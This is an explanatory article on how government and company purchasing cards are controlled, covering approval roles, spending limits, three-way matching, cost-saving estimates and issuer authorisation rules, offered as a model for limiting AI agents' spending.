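# Company purchasing card controls as a model for AI agent spending

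## What is a purchasing card, and who controls its use?

A purchasing card is a payment card that an organisation issues to an employee for business purchases, with the bill going to the organisation. Since the 1980s, firms and governments have used the cards to let staff make small purchases directly from a seller, without sending each order through a purchasing department. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 13*, which covers smaller purchases by United States government agencies, defines the card as one that authorised staff use "to acquire and to pay for supplies and services". One employee can therefore choose an item and commit the organisation to paying for it in a single step.

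Purchasing cards are one way to handle a general problem of delegation. A principal, the party whose money is spent, wants someone else to buy things without asking permission each time. The buyer, or delegate, may be an employee or, more recently, an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, including purchases, with little or no step-by-step instruction. The principal cannot see everything the delegate sees or does. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, but "delegate" is clearer than "agent" now that "agent" so often means software.

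Hidden action is the part of the delegate's conduct that the principal cannot observe. A finance department that sees a $180 charge from a hardware shop does not know whether the buyer compared prices, or whether the purchase went to the workshop or the buyer's garage. To find out, somebody has to ask for the receipt, read it and perhaps visit the workshop, and the buyer has to stop work to answer. That effort is the monitoring cost, and on a small purchase it can exceed the loss it would prevent. For this reason, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires staff to check whether the price of the smallest purchases is fair only if they suspect it is not or have nothing to compare it with, since checking may cost more than the overcharging it would uncover.

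The problem matters again because payment firms began issuing company cards to AI agents in 2026. Corpay, a business payments company, launched one that year, as The Paypers reported in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI-driven payments*. Mercury, a financial technology firm, offers cards that let a company's AI agent make purchases without a person approving each one, within a budget and from sellers that the company chooses, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*.

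### The people around the card

Private firms rarely publish their card rules or audits, so the fullest public account of how a programme works comes from the US federal government. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the government's SmartPay programme. It has 4.5 million accounts of all kinds across more than 250 agencies, other organisations and tribal governments, according to *Purchase Training*, GSA SmartPay's course for cardholders and the people who supervise them. Some of the rules exist only because the buyer is a government, but a company needs most of the same roles, whatever it calls them.

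The organisation issues each card to an employee, the cardholder, and nobody else may use it, not even the cardholder's supervisor. The approving official, who is typically that supervisor, authorises purchases or reviews the statement afterwards. *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, calls this official the "first line of defense" against misuse. A programme coordinator above them opens and closes accounts, sets each card's limits, deals with the bank and audits transactions. A cardholder who wants a higher limit has to ask the approving official or the coordinator.

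Three parties outside the organisation take part in a purchase, but none of them can tell whether the buyer's office needed what was bought. The issuing bank (Citibank or U.S. Bank, for federal cards) provides the account, sends the monthly statement and collects payment. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the payment between bank and seller and determines where the card works. GSA SmartPay's *Key Players in the Process* lists this role under "brands". The seller supplies the goods.

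Auditors want different people to request, approve, receive and pay for a purchase, which they call segregation of duties. The person who places an order should not also approve it or take delivery. This is harder to maintain with a card, whose convenience comes from letting one person do several of these tasks. The Congressional Research Service found that at many agencies one cardholder may perform two tasks that the rules would separate. Small offices also have fewer people to share the tasks. In fiscal year 2002, federal programmes ranged from 214,000 cardholders at the Department of Defense to one at the US Tax Court, according to GAO's *Audit Guide* (2003), a manual from Congress's audit agency for people who inspect card programmes.

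Travel cards and virtual cards are closely related to purchasing cards. A travel card covers an employee's trips, and in the federal programme the bank usually bills the traveller, who pays and then claims the money back. A virtual card is a card number without the plastic, and the issuer can restrict it far more tightly than an ordinary card. For example, the number that the spending-management firm Ramp generates for an AI agent works at one seller, up to the requested amount, and expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours, according to Ramp's *Agent Cards*.

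### Limits and thresholds

The coordinator sets two spending limits on a federal card. The single-purchase limit is the most the cardholder may charge in one transaction. The cumulative limit is the most the cardholder may charge in a month, and it cannot be lower than the single-purchase limit. The coordinator can also block sellers by merchant category code, a four-digit code for a seller's line of business, so that a card for workshop supplies is declined at a casino.

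A card's cumulative limit caps the total loss from misuse. With a single-purchase limit of $500 and a monthly limit of $4,000, a dishonest cardholder can make eight $500 purchases before the card stops working, and the organisation can lose up to $4,000 each month until someone notices. An office with 50 such cards could lose up to $200,000 a month, so the number of cards matters as much as the limit on each.

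The micro-purchase threshold is the most a US agency may legally spend on a purchase without seeking competing quotes, provided the buyer considers the price reasonable. It was $2,500 when it took effect in December 1994, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*, and has been $15,000 since 1 October 2025, with lower figures for construction and some services and higher ones for emergencies. Agencies need not let every cardholder spend that much. GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), the bulletin that announced the increase, advises agencies to consider what they need to buy before raising card limits to match. Cardholders can still use a card to place and pay for an order above the threshold, but someone must first have arranged the purchase under the fuller contracting rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids split purchases,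 in which a buyer divides one purchase into several so that each part stays under a limit.

### One $180 purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a mechanic in a federal maintenance workshop needs a cordless drill, and a nearby hardware shop sells a suitable one for $180. The workshop's office manager holds the purchasing card.

The mechanic asks the cardholder for the drill, and she is the first person who can refuse. She must check that the workshop needs it for official work and that there is money in the budget. Many agencies also require a manager's approval before each purchase, so the approving official can refuse too. In other agencies, the approving official first sees the purchase on the monthly statement, so only the cardholder considers it before the organisation is committed to paying.

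Next she has to decide where to buy. Federal staff must try certain sources before an ordinary shop, beginning with the government's own stock and other agencies' surplus. She does not need competing quotes for a $180 purchase. According to the GSA SmartPay course, she should do basic comparison shopping and briefly note the reasons for her choice, but nobody else checks her reasoning at this stage.

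At the till, the payment system checks the amount and the kind of seller against the limits and blocks on the office manager's account. It declines the $180 charge if it would take her over either spending limit. The system doesn't check what she is buying, so a $180 barbecue from the same shop would be approved as easily as the drill. She should check the receipt before she leaves, because federal purchases on these cards should be free of state sales tax, and the bank will not accept a dispute over tax that the shop wrongly added.

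Back at the workshop, she enters the purchase in her log, and a second employee should inspect the drill and sign for it. This signature is the main safeguard against her keeping the drill for herself, but cardholders are required to get it only "when possible" and must otherwise record why they could not.

The bank sends the cardholder a monthly statement. She usually has three to five days to match each charge to a receipt and query any errors. If she finds a duplicate charge or one for something she never ordered, she contacts the seller first and then the bank. She has 90 days from the transaction to open a dispute.

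The statement then goes to the approving official, who may not know about the drill. According to the Congressional Research Service, card statements are rarely itemised. They usually give the seller's name and the amount, here a hardware shop and $180, so the official needs the receipt to see what was bought. In the GSA SmartPay course, the official's job is to check the receipts and the log, ask the cardholder about anything doubtful, and report unresolved cases to the coordinator and, where agency policy requires it, to the agency's inspector general.

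How closely an approving official checks purchases depends a good deal on the official's instructions. The GAO manual describes the Navy's procedure in September 2001, under which approving officials were to presume that every charge was proper unless the cardholder told them otherwise in writing. They still had to catch "blatantly improper" purchases, but the Navy relied on cardholders to report their own less obvious ones.

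Payment is the last step. A certifying official, often the same person as the approving official, certifies that the payment is legal and correct, and a billing office pays the bank. For the Navy, a clerk at the Defense Department's finance service confirmed that the certification form was complete, ran some automated and manual checks, and combined the day's certified bills into one electronic transfer to Citibank. The finance service relied on the approving official's signature for everything else. Several people have handled the purchase by now, but perhaps only two of them, the office manager and whoever signed for the delivery, have seen the drill.

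### Preventive and detective controls

Preventive controls can stop a purchase before the money moves, while detective controls find a bad purchase afterward. *Preventive and Detective Controls in Federal Award Compliance*, a Graduate School USA training text, lists audits, reviews and supervisory oversight among detective controls. For the drill, the preventive controls were the office manager's own judgment, any approval her agency required in advance, and the automatic check at the till, while all later controls were detective.

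The approving official's monthly review takes place before the agency pays the bank, but too late to prevent the purchase. By then the shop has handed over the drill and the agency owes the money, because SmartPay's terms make the government liable for any charge an authorised cardholder makes, even for something she had no permission to buy. (The government is not liable when an outsider uses the card without authority and the cardholder gains nothing.) If the shop will not take the drill back, the agency must pay the $180 and then recover it from the cardholder. The official could have prevented the charge by reviewing the purchase before she made it.

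That is a good reason to put preventive controls first, as GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) now urges federal managers to do. But it doesn't mean that every purchase should wait for a supervisor's approval. The delay is also a monitoring cost, because the mechanic has no drill while waiting.

### Fraudulent, improper and abusive purchases

US auditors have standard terms for the purchases these controls are meant to catch. The GAO manual defines a fraudulent purchase as one of unauthorised goods or services for somebody's personal use or gain. The office manager commits fraud if she buys the drill for her own garage, and so does a shop that knowingly bills for a drill it never supplied, or a thief who uses her card number. GAO's auditors call a purchase "potentially fraudulent" until a court has convicted someone.

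An improper purchase serves the government's business but breaks a law, regulation or policy. Buying from an ordinary shop when the rules name a supplier is improper, and so is a split purchase, even if every item goes to the workshop. In an abusive purchase, the goods are permitted but the terms are excessive, the need is doubtful, or both. One cardholder bought bedside clock radios at $349 each when other models cost about $15.

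These categories overlap in practice. GAO's auditors use expensive day planners as an example of improper purchases, because staff should have bought them from a designated supplier for about $40, and also of abusive purchases, because of the price. The GSA SmartPay course gives a cardholder who buys his own lunch because he has no cash as an example of misuse, but elsewhere it treats any intentional unofficial use of the card as attempted fraud. Counts of "fraud" or "misuse" from different audits are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each set of auditors defined the terms.

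Each kind requires different evidence to detect. A second signature at delivery may reveal that a drill never reached the workshop. Card records alone can point to a split purchase, because it is easy to search for two charges at the same shop on the same day, each just under the limit. An abusive purchase may have complete and accurate paperwork, so someone who knows the work has to judge whether a workshop that needed a drill needed a $600 one.

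## What did purchasing cards replace, and which checks were given up?

Purchasing cards replaced the purchase order for small purchases. A purchase order is a written order that a purchasing department sends to a supplier on behalf of whoever needs the goods. Several people handle it, and they do most of their checks before the company pays. For a $180 drill, their time can cost a large fraction of its price. Cards save money by removing some of those people, which also removes their checks, so the savings and the lost checks have to be considered together.

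### The purchasing cycle

Suppose the maintenance workshop needs 100 pairs of work gloves. Under the full purchasing cycle, six things happen:

1. The workshop fills in a requisition, an internal form that states what it needs, how many, and which budget the money should come from.
2. The manager responsible for that budget approves the requisition, and the finance office confirms that the budget has enough money left.
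3. A buyer in the purchasing department chooses a supplier, agrees a price of $12.00 a pair and sends a purchase order, which commits the organisation to the purchase.
4. A storekeeper counts the gloves when they arrive and signs a receiving report.
5. The supplier sends an invoice to accounts payable, the finance staff who pay suppliers.
6. Accounts payable compares the invoice with the purchase order and the receiving report, and then pays.

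US agencies used much the same procedure for small purchases before they had cards. *Charging Ahead* (Whiteman, 2000), a law thesis on the federal card programme, describes the steps. A clerk typed a purchase request, an official signed it, and it went to the finance office and then to a contracting officer, the only person in the chain who could buy anything. Employees often waited weeks, and sometimes months. According to the Congressional Research Service, even a routine order for office supplies typically went through a contracting officer.

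### Which frauds does each separation block?

Segregation of duties is one reason the cycle is slow. According to GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), federal standards call for different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the goods.

An employee who can both add suppliers to the payment system and approve their invoices can register a company in a cousin's name and bill the employer for work that nobody did. Putting a colleague in charge of the supplier list makes this fraud harder, because the colleague has to accept the cousin's company first. A separate receiving report makes it harder still, because somebody else has to confirm that the work was done.

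Separating the buyer from the storekeeper protects the goods from theft. A buyer who also takes delivery can order 100 pairs of gloves, take 20 home and report that all 100 arrived. This happens with purchasing cards when the cardholder also receives the goods. The Congressional Research Service cites three Navy cardholders who ordered and received $500,000 of goods for themselves before anyone caught them.

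Companies keep the buyer away from payment to guard against inflated invoices. Suppose the buyer and the supplier agree to bill the gloves at $15.00 and share the extra $3.00. An accounts payable clerk who has the purchase order will see that the price should be $12.00. But if the buyer also writes $15.00 on the purchase order, the invoice will match it, and only the manager who approves the order or a rule that requires competing quotes is likely to expose the price.

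In all three cases, a dishonest employee needs a colleague who is careless or also dishonest. Segregation of duties therefore raises the number of people who must take part in a fraud, but it does not prevent a purchase that everyone involved wants to make.

### A three-way match with numbers

The comparison in step six is called a three-way match. Accounts payable pays an invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Suppose the workshop ordered 100 pairs of gloves at $12.00, the storekeeper counted 96, and the supplier's invoice is for 100 pairs at $12.40.

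The invoice comes to 100 × $12.40 = $1,240.00. The organisation owes only for the gloves it received, at the agreed price, which is 96 × $12.00 = $1,152.00. The $88.00 difference consists of $49.60 for the four missing pairs at the invoiced price and $38.40 for the extra 40 cents on each of the 96 pairs that arrived.

Most small differences come from rounding, freight or honest error, and a clerk's time costs more than many of them are worth. Organisations therefore set a tolerance, a difference below which they pay without querying the invoice. If the tolerance is 2% of the amount owed, the clerk can ignore anything up to $23.04. The $88.00 discrepancy is 7.6%, so the clerk holds the invoice, asks the storekeeper to recount and asks the buyer whether the price changed. The supplier then sends four more pairs, corrects the bill, or does both.

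How an organisation applies its tolerance matters as much as the percentage. Suppose it allowed 5% on quantity and, separately, 5% on price. The gloves are 4% short and 3.3% too expensive, so both tests would pass and the organisation would overpay by the full $88.00. A supplier who worked out the rule could keep adding 3% to every invoice.

A three-way match also misses some problems whatever its tolerance. All three documents will agree even if the workshop already has 500 pairs of gloves in a cupboard and doesn't need more, or if the buyer accepted a poor price at the start. Collusion can also get past the match. If a storekeeper signs for 100 pairs when 96 arrived, in return for a share of the difference, the clerk gets a receiving report that supports the false invoice. The match establishes that the organisation is paying for what it ordered and what someone says it received. The manager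 in step two has to judge whether it should order the gloves at all.

### How the US government moved to cards

In March 1982, President Reagan ordered federal agencies to reduce the administrative cost of buying (Executive Order 12352). Several agencies tested a commercial charge card in 1986 and found that it cost less than their other purchasing methods, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996). GSA made the card available across government in 1989, and federal staff charged only $9 million to it that year.

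Card use grew slowly at first because agencies did not have to take part and many resisted. In 1993 the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's programme to make government cheaper, estimated that agencies could save $180 million a year by putting half of their small purchases on cards. The following year Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which created the micro-purchase threshold and exempted purchases below it from the usual competition requirement, the Buy American Act and a rule that reserved small contracts for small businesses. An executive order in October 1994 directed agencies to let the offices that needed the goods make these purchases themselves.

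The 1994 legal changes mattered more than the card itself, because a contracting officer could have paid by card while keeping every earlier check. Once the law removed most of the reasons to involve a contracting officer, agencies could give the card to workshop staff.

Card spending rose from $922 million in fiscal year 1994 to $12.3 billion in 2000 and $17.8 billion in 2006, according to GAO's 2008 audit. By then, micro-purchases made up 97% of card transactions and about 57% of spending. GAO's *Purchase Cards* notes that from 1994 to 2003, agencies mainly looked for ways to use the card more. *The Impact of Changing Patterns of Commercial Card Use* (Palmer, Gupta and Palmer, 2015) uses GSA's records to show that spending peaked at $19.8 billion in 2008 and had fallen to $16.9 billion by 2013. The armed forces accounted for most of the decline after 2010.

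### The checks that disappeared or moved

A purchasing card eliminates some of the checks in the purchasing cycle, shifts others to the cardholder, and delays the rest until after the seller has been paid.

| Question | With a purchase order | With a purchasing card |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation need it? | A manager approves the requisition | The cardholder decides; some agencies also require a manager's approval |
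| Is there money for it? | The finance office confirms this before the order | The cardholder checks the budget |
| Is the price reasonable? | A professional buyer chooses the supplier | The cardholder chooses, without competing quotes below the threshold |
| Is the supplier genuine? | Staff add each supplier to the payment system | The organisation pays only the bank |
| Did the goods arrive? | A storekeeper signs before payment | A second employee signs if possible, often after the bank has paid the seller |
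| Is the bill correct? | Accounts payable matches three documents before payment | The cardholder and approving official check receipts against the monthly statement |

The change in timing is clearest in the British government's card programme, which began in 1997. According to the National Audit Office's *The Government Procurement Card* (2012), the card company pays the supplier, then sends the department a list of transactions to review. Under the older system, a department could refuse to pay an invoice it objected to, but with a card it has to dispute the charge or ask for the money back.

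Purchasing cards remove almost all checks on suppliers. A department that buys through purchase orders has to add every supplier to its system and keep the details up to date. When it buys by card, it does this only for the card company. The National Audit Office rightly counts this as a saving, but maintaining supplier records also makes it harder for an employee to pay an invented supplier.

The rules still required approval in advance, but in practice it could be very general. GSA's contract with the first card bank required agencies to have procedures for approving purchases and making sure that funds were available before anyone bought anything. When GAO tested federal purchases for its 2008 audit, it accepted a blanket authorisation for routine purchases as evidence of approval, provided that an official reviewed the purchases later. The rules also still required a second person to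 receive what was bought, although GAO estimated that 34% of purchases had no evidence of this.

Whiteman objects to the lack of public data on card purchases. The government published detailed data on its other contracts, but only a one-page summary of card purchases in its annual procurement report. Outsiders could not see what agencies bought by card, from whom or at what price, so they could not tell whether cardholders were paying more than contracting officers would have. He argues that agencies gave up competition and public scrutiny for efficiency without measuring what either was worth.

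Cards did add one new kind of check. The bank's records list every purchase by cardholder, date, amount and seller, and agencies told GAO in the 1990s that this trail was more complete and easier to follow than their paper files. The Postal Service's inspectors wrote software that let a few people search thousands of transactions remotely. These are detective controls, which find problems after a purchase, and they don't replace having a storekeeper see the goods.

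### What does each route cost?

The case for giving up these checks is that they cost more than they were worth on small purchases. There are many estimates of the saving, but they vary widely, and several come from organisations with an interest in selling or running card programmes.

The Purchase Card Council, a group of officials from several agencies, produced the most influential federal estimate of the savings from cards. In 1994 it compared cards with purchase orders at 17 organisations by adding up the cost of staff time for requesting, buying, receiving and paying. Cards were cheaper at all 17, by an average of about $54 a purchase, but the saving ranged from $1.42 at one organisation to more than $142 at another. Several agencies that had not taken part adopted the $54 figure as their own.

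The Postal Service instead compared the shortest time staff needed to complete a purchase with and without a card, using purchases that needed no competing quotes. The quickest purchase without a card took eight times as long, a difference of $15.65 in labour. Paying the bank once a month instead of paying each supplier saved about another $6.

For private firms, most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who run card programmes. PYMNTS's *P-Cards Not Reaching Their Full Procurement Potential* reports a survey of 3,408 programme administrators at corporate customers of large banks. It was conducted by Gupta and Palmer, two of the researchers who studied federal card spending. The Journal of Accountancy reported another survey, funded by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Smart Cities Dive gives figures from a survey of US cities and counties. Visa commissioned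 a study from the consultants Deloitte & Touche and used it in its advertising, according to American Banker's *Visa Claims Big Savings with Purchasing Cards*.

| Estimate | Purchase order | Card | Saving per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 federal organisations, average (GAO) | – | – | $54 |
| US Department of Agriculture (GAO) | $77 | $32 | $45 |
| US Postal Service (GAO) | – | – | $22 |
| US Air Force (Whiteman) | – | – | $15 |
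| US Army (Whiteman) | – | – | $93 |
| US Navy (Whiteman) | – | – | $114 |
| Corporate card administrators (PYMNTS) | $89.99 | $20.14 | $69.85 |
| Accountants' institute survey (Journal of Accountancy) | $91 | $15 | $76 |
| Cities and counties (Smart Cities Dive) | $111 | $29 | $82 |
| Visa's study (American Banker) | $83 | $23 | $60 |

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between the Navy's estimate of the staff effort in a small purchase and the Air Force's much lower one. GAO found that most of the federal studies counted the time that ordinary office staff spent on a purchase order, such as finding a supplier and preparing the request, but only about half counted the time the same staff spent placing card orders or checking card statements. A study that leaves out the cardholder's work makes the card look cheaper than it is. GAO did not verify the agencies' cost data,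 and it concluded that no single figure could reliably represent the saving across government.

GSA nevertheless uses a single figure for the saving per purchase, which it put at $53.77 in 1999 and later at $70. On an archived page with spending figures for fiscal year 2010, GSA claims savings of $1.7 billion a year compared with written purchase orders. GAO's 2008 audit repeats a GSA claim of $1.8 billion. Palmer and colleagues' calculations show that such totals come from multiplying the number of purchases by $70. Federal staff made 25.3 million card purchases in 2006, and 25.3 million × $70 is $1.77 billion. GSA's *Benefits of the Program* gives a lower total of $1.34 billion for fiscal year 2022, also at $70 a purchase. The total fell because staff made fewer purchases. GSA apparently kept the same saving per purchase for 12 years, although pay, software and purchasing methods all changed.

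The $70 and the $1.7 billion are claims by the agency that runs the programme, but *Paperwork Over Plastic* (Thomas, 2025), an article for the payments industry, credits both to GAO. Readers would naturally mistake them for an auditor's findings.

British government departments had long justified their purchasing cards with a 1998 study by the accounting firm KPMG, which found a saving of £28 a purchase. In 2012 the National Audit Office concluded that this figure was out of date because it compared cards with paper systems that departments no longer used. The auditors asked the Ministry of Justice to estimate how long each step of a purchase took and who did it, then applied average salaries. A card purchase cost about £5, or 35%, less than an order from the ministry's online catalogue. This was a small exercise, with one type of purchase for each route, and it left out the cost of setting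 up suppliers and catalogues. Central government made 1.75 million card purchases in 2010–11, so the saving would be £49 million at the old rate and less than £9 million at the new one. The Cabinet Office later promised an up-to-date business case, according to UK Parliament's *Government Procurement Card*.

Private firms have seen the same change. *How Efficient Is Your Procurement Process?* (2026), by the benchmarking organisation APQC, puts the cost of processing a purchase order at about $14 to more than $54. A firm that spends only about $14 per order cannot save $70 by switching to a card. The card saves less when orders cost less to process, and it would save even less if software could do the matching for a few cents.

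### Did the time saved become money saved?

All these estimates put a monetary value on staff time. Saving an hour of a clerk's time doesn't by itself reduce the payroll, so an agency saves money only if it then employs fewer clerks or the clerk does something useful with the hour.

The Department of the Interior told GAO that its purchasing staff had fallen by 12% since 1993 and that the purchasing card had helped it cope. The Social Security Administration expected to lose about a third of its finance staff in fiscal year 1996 and hoped that having fewer bills to pay would help. But these cuts were part of a government-wide plan to eliminate 272,900 jobs, and agencies turned to cards partly because they were losing staff anyway. The card probably made the cuts less damaging, but it is harder to credit it with the money they saved.

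Work also moved from one office to another. The workshop's office manager now does the buying and the record-keeping on top of her own job. In 1990, GAO warned that finance offices could lose some of the time they had gained because they had to collect individual cardholders' statements. Florida's government estimated a saving of $60 a purchase, but Florida TaxWatch said the exact amount would depend on how thoroughly each agency redesigned its purchasing. An agency that issues cards and keeps its old forms pays for both systems. The Department of Agriculture, by contrast, closed a payment system that had cost $400,000 a year and expected automation to cut the cost of a card purchase from $32 to $17.

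Refunds are the only benefit that agencies receive as cash. Banks pay agencies a share of what they spend, and according to GSA's *Statistics and Reports*, refunds on all types of card came to $506 million on $39.7 billion of spending in fiscal year 2024. That is about 1.3%, or $5.60 on an average transaction of $441. Whiteman doubts that this is a real gain, because sellers pay a fee on every card sale and are likely to recover it through higher prices. He argues that a price rise of just 1% would cost agencies far more than they receive in refunds. Agencies spent $10.2 billion on purchasing cards in 1999, so a 1% rise would have cost them $102 million, while refunds on all federal cards came to $55 million. No one has shown that prices rose by that much, and most shops charge card and cash customers the same, so an agency that went back to cheques might still pay the higher prices.

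Agencies may also have missed a larger saving from volume discounts. By 2004, federal cardholders were making billions of dollars of small purchases, many from the same large sellers, and GAO recommended that agencies use that volume to negotiate lower prices. Cardholders buying separately pay the listed price unless someone, such as a central purchasing department, has negotiated for the whole organisation.

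Cards also made purchasing faster, a benefit the labour estimates don't include. In Gupta and Palmer's survey, goods arrived 2.9 days after someone identified the need when the firm used a card, compared with 9.9 days when it used a purchase order. When the Department of Veterans Affairs tried cards in offices that buy books and tools for veterans in retraining, the veterans waited 22 days less on average.

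### The break-even calculation

Whether an organisation gains by dropping the checks depends on how much misuse it lets in. Let *S* be the saving on each purchase, *m* the extra share of purchases that people misuse because the checks have gone, and *L* the average loss when they do. The card is worth having if

*S* > *m* × *L*

and the break-even misuse rate is *S* ÷ *L*.

Whether purchasing cards save more than is lost to misuse can depend on which estimate of the paperwork savings is right. An office that makes 1,000 card purchases a year, at the 2013 federal average of $851, would lose 20 × $851 = $17,020 a year if 2% of them were misused and the whole amount was lost each time. If each purchase saves $70, as GSA estimates, the office saves $70,000 and comes out $52,980 ahead. If each saves $15, the Air Force's estimate, the office saves $15,000 and ends up $2,020 worse off.

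The break-even rates differ just as widely. The rows below count each misused purchase as a total loss and use the average purchase amount closest in date to each estimate.

| Saving per purchase | Average purchase | Break-even misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| $54 (17 federal organisations) | $375 (1995) | 14.4% |
| $15 (Air Force) | $446 (1997) | 3.4% |
| $70 (GSA) | $851 (2013) | 8.2% |
| £28 (KPMG, 1998) | £184 (2010–11) | 15.2% |
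| £5 (Ministry of Justice) | £184 (2010–11) | 2.7% |

With the higher savings, roughly one purchase in seven would have to be stolen before the card lost money, which is very unlikely in an office that still reviews its statements. A break-even rate of 2.7% leaves much less room for theft.

The formula also helps explain why cards suit small purchases. The paperwork for a $100 order costs about as much as for a $2,000 one, but the possible loss on the larger order is 20 times as great. If 2% of purchases are misused and the whole price is lost, a saving of $70 per purchase justifies dropping the checks on purchases up to $3,500 ($70 ÷ 0.02), and a saving of $15 only up to $750. At the current federal threshold of $15,000, a $70 saving justifies dropping them only if less than 0.5% of purchases are misused. The real saving on a purchase that size is probably larger, because without the higher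 threshold the agency would have to seek competing quotes.

Purchase orders do not prevent all fraud, so *m* should include only the misuse that the old checks would have stopped. *L* varies with the type of misuse. An employee who takes a drill home costs the organisation its full price, but an abusive purchase wastes only the amount above what a reasonable purchase would have cost, and a purchase from the wrong supplier may waste nothing. *S* has to be net of the time cardholders and approving officials spend on logs, receipts and statements, which many published estimates leave out.

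An average loss can also be misleading, because a few large frauds may account for most of the money lost. One $100,000 fraud cancels the savings from about 1,430 purchases if each saves $70, or about 6,670 if each saves $15. The cumulative limit on each card is therefore part of the calculation.

The misuse rate is the hardest term to estimate. In 1996, GAO found no evidence that the growth of the programme had increased abuse, but it relied largely on reviews by the agencies' own inspectors and auditors. In a 2008 audit, it found many fraudulent purchases but said it could not determine how common they were across government. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A GAO official told the Senate that opportunities for fraud arise when cardholders know that nobody is properly reviewing their purchases, so an organisation that stops checking because misuse is rare may see misuse increase.

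## What can a card's limits stop at the moment of purchase?

Authorisation is the automatic check in which the card issuer approves or declines a charge while the buyer waits. It takes a few seconds and no staff time, so checking a $5 purchase takes an organisation no more work than checking a $5,000 one. But the issuer sees only a short message about the amount and the seller, which limits the rules it can apply.

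### What does the issuer know?

When the office manager pays $180 for the workshop's drill, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it through the card network to the bank that issued her card. The request carries the card number, the amount, the date and time, and the seller's name, location and merchant category code. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide from a payments company that issues cards for other businesses, gives a sample request in which "Acme Supplies" of San Francisco asks for $99.00 under category code 5045, which covers computers and software. The sample doesn't identify what Acme is selling.

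Some sellers add details of the purchase. The *Stripe.Issuing.Authorization* documentation for stripity_stripe, a software library that connects to Stripe, describes these details as optional and warns that some sellers' breakdowns of the total are unreliable.

The issuer then runs its checks in order. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first confirms that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the charge is within the customer's spending rules. If the charge fails any of these checks, Stripe declines it. If it passes, Stripe can also request approval from the customer's server, which has two seconds to reply. A firm can use this step to apply its own rules, such as requiring that the seller match an open order.

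If the firm's server does not reply in time, Stripe follows a default that the firm has chosen. Defaulting to "approve" lets charges through without the firm's own check, while defaulting to "decline" stops employees from paying. Occasionally Stripe itself fails to answer the card network, which may then decide from standing instructions. The network's approval counts even if Stripe had meant to decline the charge.

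### Why can the final amount be different?

An approval only reserves the money. The seller collects it at settlement, normally within 24 hours. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*.

Some sellers don't know the final amount when they ask for approval. A fuel pump in the United States first requests $1 to test the card, and the issuer holds $100 by default. A hotel might get approval for $100 and then request another $20 for room service, which gives the issuer a second chance to refuse. A restaurant can add a tip after the approval without requesting approval again.

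Limits do not apply at settlement, when the seller collects the money. In one of Stripe's examples, a seller gets approval for $75 and then collects $92. If the card had an $80 single-purchase limit, the issuer would approve the $75 and the seller would still collect $12 over the limit. The firm can dispute the extra $17 within 110 days, but only after the seller has collected it.

A few sellers collect money without any approval. Airlines do this legitimately when they sell food on a plane without an internet connection. A card programme cannot block these charges and has to dispute any that are fraudulent, as the developer sampoder explains in *Card transactions*, a technical guide to the HCB card programme.

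### Which rules can an issuer apply?

Issuers offer broadly similar rules, although not every issuer offers all of them.

| Rule | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purchase limit | One large purchase | Several smaller ones, including the parts of a split purchase |
| Cumulative limit | Spending above a daily or monthly total | Any misuse below the total |
| Count of purchases | A rapid run of charges | A few large charges |
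| Allowed or blocked category codes | Whole lines of business | The wrong item from a permitted kind of shop |
| Named sellers | Every seller that is not on the list | The wrong item from a seller on the list |
| Expiry date | New purchases after a project ends | Misuse before that date |
| Single-use number | A second charge to the same number | A bad first purchase |

U.S. Bank also lets a business choose the days of the week on which a card works, and block online or foreign purchases.

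The details of a rule can matter as much as the amount. A monthly limit on a Ramp card resets at midnight UTC on the first of the month, which is early evening on the previous day in New York. A cardholder there with a $4,000 limit could spend $4,000 that afternoon and another $4,000 that night. Stripe's running total may also lag by up to 30 seconds, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, so two charges at almost the same moment might both pass when only one should. This will rarely matter for a person at a till, but it could matter for software, which can place several orders at once.

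A limit can apply to a card or to a person. If an employee has three cards with a $1,000 limit on each, the organisation has allowed $3,000 of spending unless it also limits the employee's total. An expiry date does not always stop recurring payments, such as subscriptions. Stripe lets sellers keep taking them from an expired card, so the organisation has to cancel the card to stop them.

An organisation must list either the category codes it allows or the ones it blocks. Listing allowed codes blocks every kind of seller that nobody thought of, including legitimate ones, while listing blocked codes lets all of those sellers through.

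### One policy and three purchases

Suppose the maintenance workshop gives the office manager's card these rules:

1. Decline any purchase over $500.
2. Decline any purchase that would take the month's total over $4,000.
3. Decline any purchase after the fifth in a day.
4. Decline any seller whose category code is not for hardware shops (5251), car-parts shops (5533) or fuel pumps (5542).
5. Decline everything after 30 September, when the budget year ends.
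6. Approve everything else.

By the middle of June she has spent $1,200 that month. She then tries to make three purchases on the same day.

| Purchase | Amount | Category code | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drill for the workshop | $180 | 5251 | Approved | Yes |
| A barbecue for her own garden, from the same shop | $180 | 5251 | Approved | No |
| Electricity for the workshop's van, from a public charger | $24 | 4900 (utilities) | Declined under rule 4 | No |

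The requests for the drill and the barbecue are identical except for the time. No change to these rules would block only the barbecue, because a limit low enough to stop it would also stop the drill. Even an itemised request would not show whether a purchase was for work, since the workshop might need a barbecue for a staff event and she might want the drill for her garage. No field in the message records why the organisation needs the purchase.

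The van charge fails because the policy's author considered fuel pumps but not electric vehicles. The payments company Increase describes this problem in *Seeing like a network*. Charging networks had no category code of their own as they grew, and some banks classed them as utilities, so companies that allowed only fuel pumps began to decline legitimate charges. The card networks later created a code for vehicle charging (5552), but a seller's bank often has to reclassify the seller before the new code takes effect.

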